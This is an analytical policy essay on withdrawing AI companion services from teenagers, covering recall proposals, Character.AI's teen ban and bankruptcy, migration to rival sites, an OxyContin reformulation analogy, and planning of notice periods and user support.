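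These bills are recalls only in a loose sense. As Bernstein describes them, they mostly define the forbidden product by its features, such as simulating friendship. A company can return to the market by removing those features, but it would then be selling a different product. If it believed its companion was already safe for 15-year-olds, it would have no one to show the evidence to. The recall argument therefore depends on the agency that Bernstein proposes, because without it the bills are age limits.

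### What would a company have to prove?

Bernstein would have companies show that a companion has working safeguards, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships. Some of these would take much longer to test than others. Testers can check the safeguards in days by posing as distressed teenagers. Measuring excessive use would take months. A company could randomly give some adults the redesigned companion and others the old one, then compare how many hours each group spends on it and how many people manage to stop when they try. Damage to a child's social development might take years to appear, and children would have to use the product during the test. A recall that requires a company to rule out that damage before the companion returns is in practice a ban.

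Rare injuries cause a separate problem. If a trial of *n* users produces no cases of some injury, the highest rate that is still consistent with the result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is roughly

3 ÷ *n*

A trial of 3,000 people with no suicide attempts could rule out a rate above one in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 would take 300,000 people. No test before release will be that large, so a sensible standard would let the product return to a limited number of users, require the company to report serious incidents, and allow wider access only if the number of reports stays low. Bernstein also wants mandatory reporting and limited testing before a full return.

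Bernstein would put the burden of proof on the company. A good reason for this is that the company holds the usage records and can run the experiments. But it would also design the tests and profit from passing them, and a two-person developer could not pay for a trial whose cost OpenAI would hardly notice. European law places the burden on the authority, which has to find a breach before it can order a withdrawal.

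The burden of proof could also shift to the company once a service is withdrawn. An authority would need credible evidence of serious harm to withdraw the service, and the company would then have to show, against a published standard, that it had fixed the fault. Publishing the standard first matters, because Anthropic and the American government had no agreed test for Fable 5's return. Drug regulation suggests that a clear list of faults helps. Bernstein reports that more than a third of drug applications first get a letter listing the faults, and that most companies that reapply eventually succeed.

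ITIF's *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025) opposes removing companions at all, arguing that a ban would cut young people off from support that a safe companion can give at any hour. Ambrose, writing for the same think tank, proposes a "child flag" that would identify a user to a chatbot as a child without making everyone prove their age. The flag would protect children whose parents set it up, but these may not be the children most at risk.

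### Character.AI's ban on chats for teenagers

Character.AI, an American service where people talk to characters made by other users, has tried a partial withdrawal. On 29 October 2025, after several lawsuits over harm to children, it announced that it would end "open-ended" chats for under-18s by 25 November. Fortune (2025) reports that in the meantime it limited their chats to two hours a day, and then to less. Under-18s could still make videos and stories with the characters, and EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push* adds that they could reread their old chats.

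SiliconANGLE (2025) estimated that about 10 per cent of 20 million users were affected. The true share may have been higher, since some teenagers had surely given a false age.

To identify users under 18, the company combined its own age-guessing model with outside tools such as the identity-checking service Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. During the transition, it judged age partly by the type of character a person chose to talk to. That method will misjudge the age of some users, such as adults who like school stories and teenagers who don't. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people on the service, says that signing up with a false age was easy and that, anecdotally, young people were still getting in. Its evidence includes characters and funny conversations shared on TikTok, which cannot show how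 many people evaded the ban.

The ban's effect on use is unknown. Tom Jones reports in *Teens are upset that they can’t speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore* that the website had about 184 million visits a month when the ban began, but a later total wouldn't show the change among teenagers because it would also count adults. State attorneys general said in November 2026 that 2.1 million of the company's American accounts belonged to minors, but those minors may not have been chatting, because they were allowed to keep their accounts for other things.

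### Where some of the teenagers went

There is better evidence that rivals tried to recruit them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found Reddit threads in which many teenagers asked for alternatives and small developers replied. Dennis Colley, who launched a companion site called HereHaven in January 2026, said he was "totally trying to capitalise on it" and that his main users were roughly 16 to 25. Minh Luong's site, OpenCharacter, drew its first users from Character.AI communities and grew to 100,000, by his account. It let people connect models that had their safeguards removed.

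An hour on sites like those the Bureau reviewed may well be more harmful than an hour on Character.AI. Many of them required only a ticked box as proof of age. One popular character was looking for a "perfect suicide partner". The developer of another site, Seewa AI, could read every conversation, although the site told users their chats were encrypted.

But the sites have few users compared with the roughly two million teenagers who lost their chats. Seewa had nearly 400 users, and the Bureau does not say how many of OpenCharacter's users were teenagers or joined because of the ban. Most of the teenagers may have stopped using chatbots, lied about their age, or switched to a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, but nobody has counted how many did each.

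Many teenagers who use AI companions would probably lose little if the services were withdrawn. In a spring 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers, reported in Robb's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, 72 per cent had used an AI companion, mainly for entertainment or out of curiosity. A third had used one for social interaction or relationships, and those who depended on it were presumably a smaller part of that third. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companions, found that some users wanted stronger protection for minors but thought a sudden, total restriction would take away something that helped them cope. They asked for time to adjust and for alternatives.

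Character.AI was losing a great deal of money before it turned any teenagers away, so its bankruptcy filing in October 2026 doesn't prove that a company can't act alone. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing the news site 404 Media, reports that in 2025 the company spent $10 million a month on computing, while its revenue never passed $5.3 million a month.

OpenAI chose a milder restriction. In August 2026 it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and it tries to enrol young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). This version aims to filter out material that promotes self-harm, violence or eating disorders (Koh, 2026, *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*). Teenagers who still have access to a chatbot have less reason to look for an unregulated one. However, a content filter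 does little for a teenager whose problem is spending five hours a night talking to a chatbot.

### OxyContin in 2010

The main warning about partial withdrawals is the case of OxyContin, a prescription painkiller whose tablets release an opioid slowly over about twelve hours. People who crushed the original tablets could snort or inject the whole dose at once. In August 2010 the maker, Purdue Pharma, replaced them with tablets that were hard to crush and turned to gel in water. This withdrew only the feature that made the drug easy to misuse, and pain patients could swallow the new tablets as before.

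Every state got the new tablets at the same time, so researchers had no untouched state to use as a comparison. In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018), the economists Alpert, Powell and Pacula relied on the fact that OxyContin misuse had been much more common in some states than in others. If the new tablets pushed people to heroin, heroin deaths should have risen most where misuse had been highest. In simplified form, they estimated

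rise in heroin deaths = *a* + *b* × earlier OxyContin misuse + *c* × earlier misuse of other painkillers

The last term keeps a state with a general opioid problem from being mistaken for one especially exposed to the new tablets. A positive *b* means heroin deaths rose more where more people had misused OxyContin in particular.

Alpert and colleagues found that OxyContin misuse fell most in the exposed states, and that heroin deaths began to rise faster there than elsewhere soon after the reformulation. They attribute up to 80 per cent of the threefold rise in heroin deaths after 2010 to the new tablets. *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic* (Evans, Lieber and Power, 2019) found that heroin deaths began climbing the month after the change, and climbed faster where both heroin and prescription opioids had been easy to get. It concludes that each opioid death prevented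 was replaced by a heroin death. Measured in deaths, remaining harm was therefore about 1, so the change did not reduce deaths overall.

People in treatment also described switching drugs. In a 2012 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Cicero, Ellis and Surratt reported interviews with 103 patients who had misused OxyContin before and after it was reformulated. Two thirds had switched to another opioid, most often heroin, and about a quarter had found a way around the new tablets' tamper resistance.

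Other changes to the drug trade at the time could have affected the results, such as Florida's closure of clinics that sold painkillers to almost anyone. Comparing states reduces this problem but does not remove it. The early studies could also have missed a slower benefit, if fewer people started misusing painkillers in later years. But Powell and Pacula reported in 2021 that the exposed states later had larger increases in deaths from fentanyl, a much stronger opioid. They attribute this to the growth of the illegal market.

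### How far does the OxyContin lesson carry to AI?

A regulator who looked only at OxyContin misuse would have wrongly judged the new tablets a success. Counting only teenagers' chats on Character.AI could lead to the same mistake.

Switching to a substitute is also easier with AI. Heroin users needed a dealer, and deaths rose most where dealers were already established. A teenager in any town can open another companion site within a minute, so a large share of attached users may switch.

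People who lose an AI companion are less likely to die from what they replace it with than people who switched from OxyContin to heroin. Heroin varies in strength from one bag to the next, and a person who misjudges it can die that night. Most companion sites, even those without safeguards, are far less dangerous. Opioid withdrawal also causes severe physical symptoms, which drive people to take whatever they can get. Losing a companion can cause real grief, but it doesn't make all substitutes equally acceptable, and some people who lost GPT-4o or a Doubao character disliked the replacements they tried. The OxyContin case therefore helps identify where to look for harm after a companion is withdrawn, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much harm there will be.

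A partial withdrawal doesn't automatically protect dependent users. When Purdue made OxyContin tablets harder to crush, the change didn't affect patients, who had no need to crush them, but it harmed the people least able to stop using the drug.

Whether a full closure would do better than a partial one depends on what the remaining users would do. Suppose a companion app causes 100 units of harm a year, 40 among teenagers and 60 among adults. An age limit leaves the adults' 60 in place. If the company closes the app entirely and adults move 70 per cent of their use to apps that are one and a half times as harmful, the adults' harm becomes 0.7 × 1.5 × 60 = 63, so they lose an app they valued and suffer slightly more harm. If they move only 40 per cent, to apps as harmful as the old one, their harm falls to 24 and the case for closing the app is much stronger.

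A partial withdrawal makes most sense when the harm is concentrated in one group or one feature, the provider can separate that group or feature from the rest, and the other users would otherwise move somewhere worse. Teenagers may do better under a full closure in one respect, because a closed app has no age check to get round. When the age check hardly works, a partial withdrawal may mostly remove the teenagers who gave their real age.

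### Planning a withdrawal

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, set out an early plan for withdrawing AI models. It borrows from cybersecurity, where companies prepare for break-ins before they happen. Its options range from blocking particular users, through limiting how often people can use a model and removing some of its abilities, to shutting it down. It advises developers to keep control over access, give a dedicated team the job of responding, and warn business customers in advance that access might be cut. It focuses on catastrophic danger from powerful models, so it says much less about users who would miss a model after it was withdrawn.

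For an AI companion, the provider should run the first round of a survey of users' wellbeing and habits before the announcement. It should also test the replacement on some of the heaviest users, measuring whether they accept it and whether they become less dependent. Average users don't much mind the change, so testing the replacement on them wouldn't show how heavy users would respond.

The provider should close the service to new users on the day of the announcement, so that more people don't become attached to something that is about to disappear. Existing users could then have some weeks' notice, perhaps with time limits that gradually shrink, like Character.AI's. No study has compared a gradual reduction with a sudden stop for AI companions, though the gradual one sounds kinder. A provider with millions of users could easily test this by randomly assigning them to different timetables.

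Dependent users need help as well as a withdrawal date. The provider can find many of them by their hours of use, without reading their chats, and offer them contact with a trained person. Crisis lines should know the date in advance so that they can add staff. These costs fall on a company that is about to lose revenue, which is a good reason to settle who pays before a service becomes popular.

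Users should also be able to export their chats, as Doubao's users could, along with their characters' descriptions, and to decide what happens to the copies the company keeps. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows what can go wrong with those copies. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) told users that they could export their data or delete their accounts, and that the company would wind the service down if it found no suitable buyer. The company then found a buyer, but Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the opening offer depended on a court order moving users' chats to the buyer without asking for further consent. By late November, forty-two attorneys general had moved to block the sale, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*.

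On 2 December the company announced that the same bidder had won the auction for the app and its models with an offer worth over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the deal includes 21 million user accounts and that the states are still objecting ahead of a December hearing.

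Bryan Jones (2026) points out in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that deleting a teenager's chats may not remove them from a model already trained on them. The FTC addressed this problem in 2022 by requiring WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy both data from children under 13 and the models built on it. A withdrawal plan should therefore cover trained models too, especially if the company might be sold.

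If the main companion companies introduced the same age limit on the same day, banned teenagers would have fewer familiar places to go. This would reduce the recruiting that followed Character.AI's ban. Competitors that agree to restrict a product risk violating competition law, so a regulator would be better placed to set the date. Small foreign sites would still ignore the limit. Bernstein suggests having Apple and Google remove them from American app stores and stopping their payments, which would work better on apps than on websites with free chat.

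After the withdrawal, later rounds of the survey should include people who have left and ask what they use now. Researchers could also use the method applied to OxyContin. They would compare places where the service had been popular with places where it had not, and see whether calls to crisis lines changed more in the first group. This would work only if the service's popularity varied a lot from place to place and its harm was common enough to show up in the figures.

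### What providers promise now

Providers promise much less than this, and mostly to software developers. OpenAI, for example, promises six months' notice before it retires models in its API. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In November 2025 it also promised to keep the weights of those models for as long as the company exists, so it could bring one back, though the promise does not oblige it to.

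The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to what O'Brien and colleagues wanted. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model if its most serious risks become unacceptable. Character.AI told paying subscribers only that it "intends" to warn them of changes to paid features. None of these promises includes a replacement tested on attached users or help for people who take the loss badly.

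### When waiting does more harm

A notice period benefits users but may harm other people. Suppose an image tool produces fake nudes of 20 people a day. Thirty days' notice would mean 600 more victims. Announcing the date could make matters worse, because users might hurry to make pictures while they can. If the weights are downloadable, users would save a copy. If the problem is a security flaw, attackers also learn from a public warning where to look.

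In general, delay is worse than an abrupt loss when

harm per day × days of notice > harm that the notice prevents

Keeping a service open does great harm when it severely injures outsiders. Closing it does almost none when users lose only the ability to hurt somebody. With an AI companion, both harms can be large and can affect the same people. A companion that encourages suicide endangers its users for as long as it stays open, but some of them may be in the most danger when it closes.

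Bernstein argues that delay is never neutral, because more people become dependent while legislators wait. This is a strong argument against postponing a decision for years, but a weaker one against a notice period of a few weeks, particularly if the service has stopped accepting new users.

A provider can often deal with the dangerous parts of a service right away and keep the rest running until the end of the notice period. With an AI companion, for example, it can switch off sexual role-play with minors within the hour and route conversations about suicide to a safer model or a person the same day. If it can't separate the dangerous part, it should close the whole service at once and focus on helping the people who lose it.
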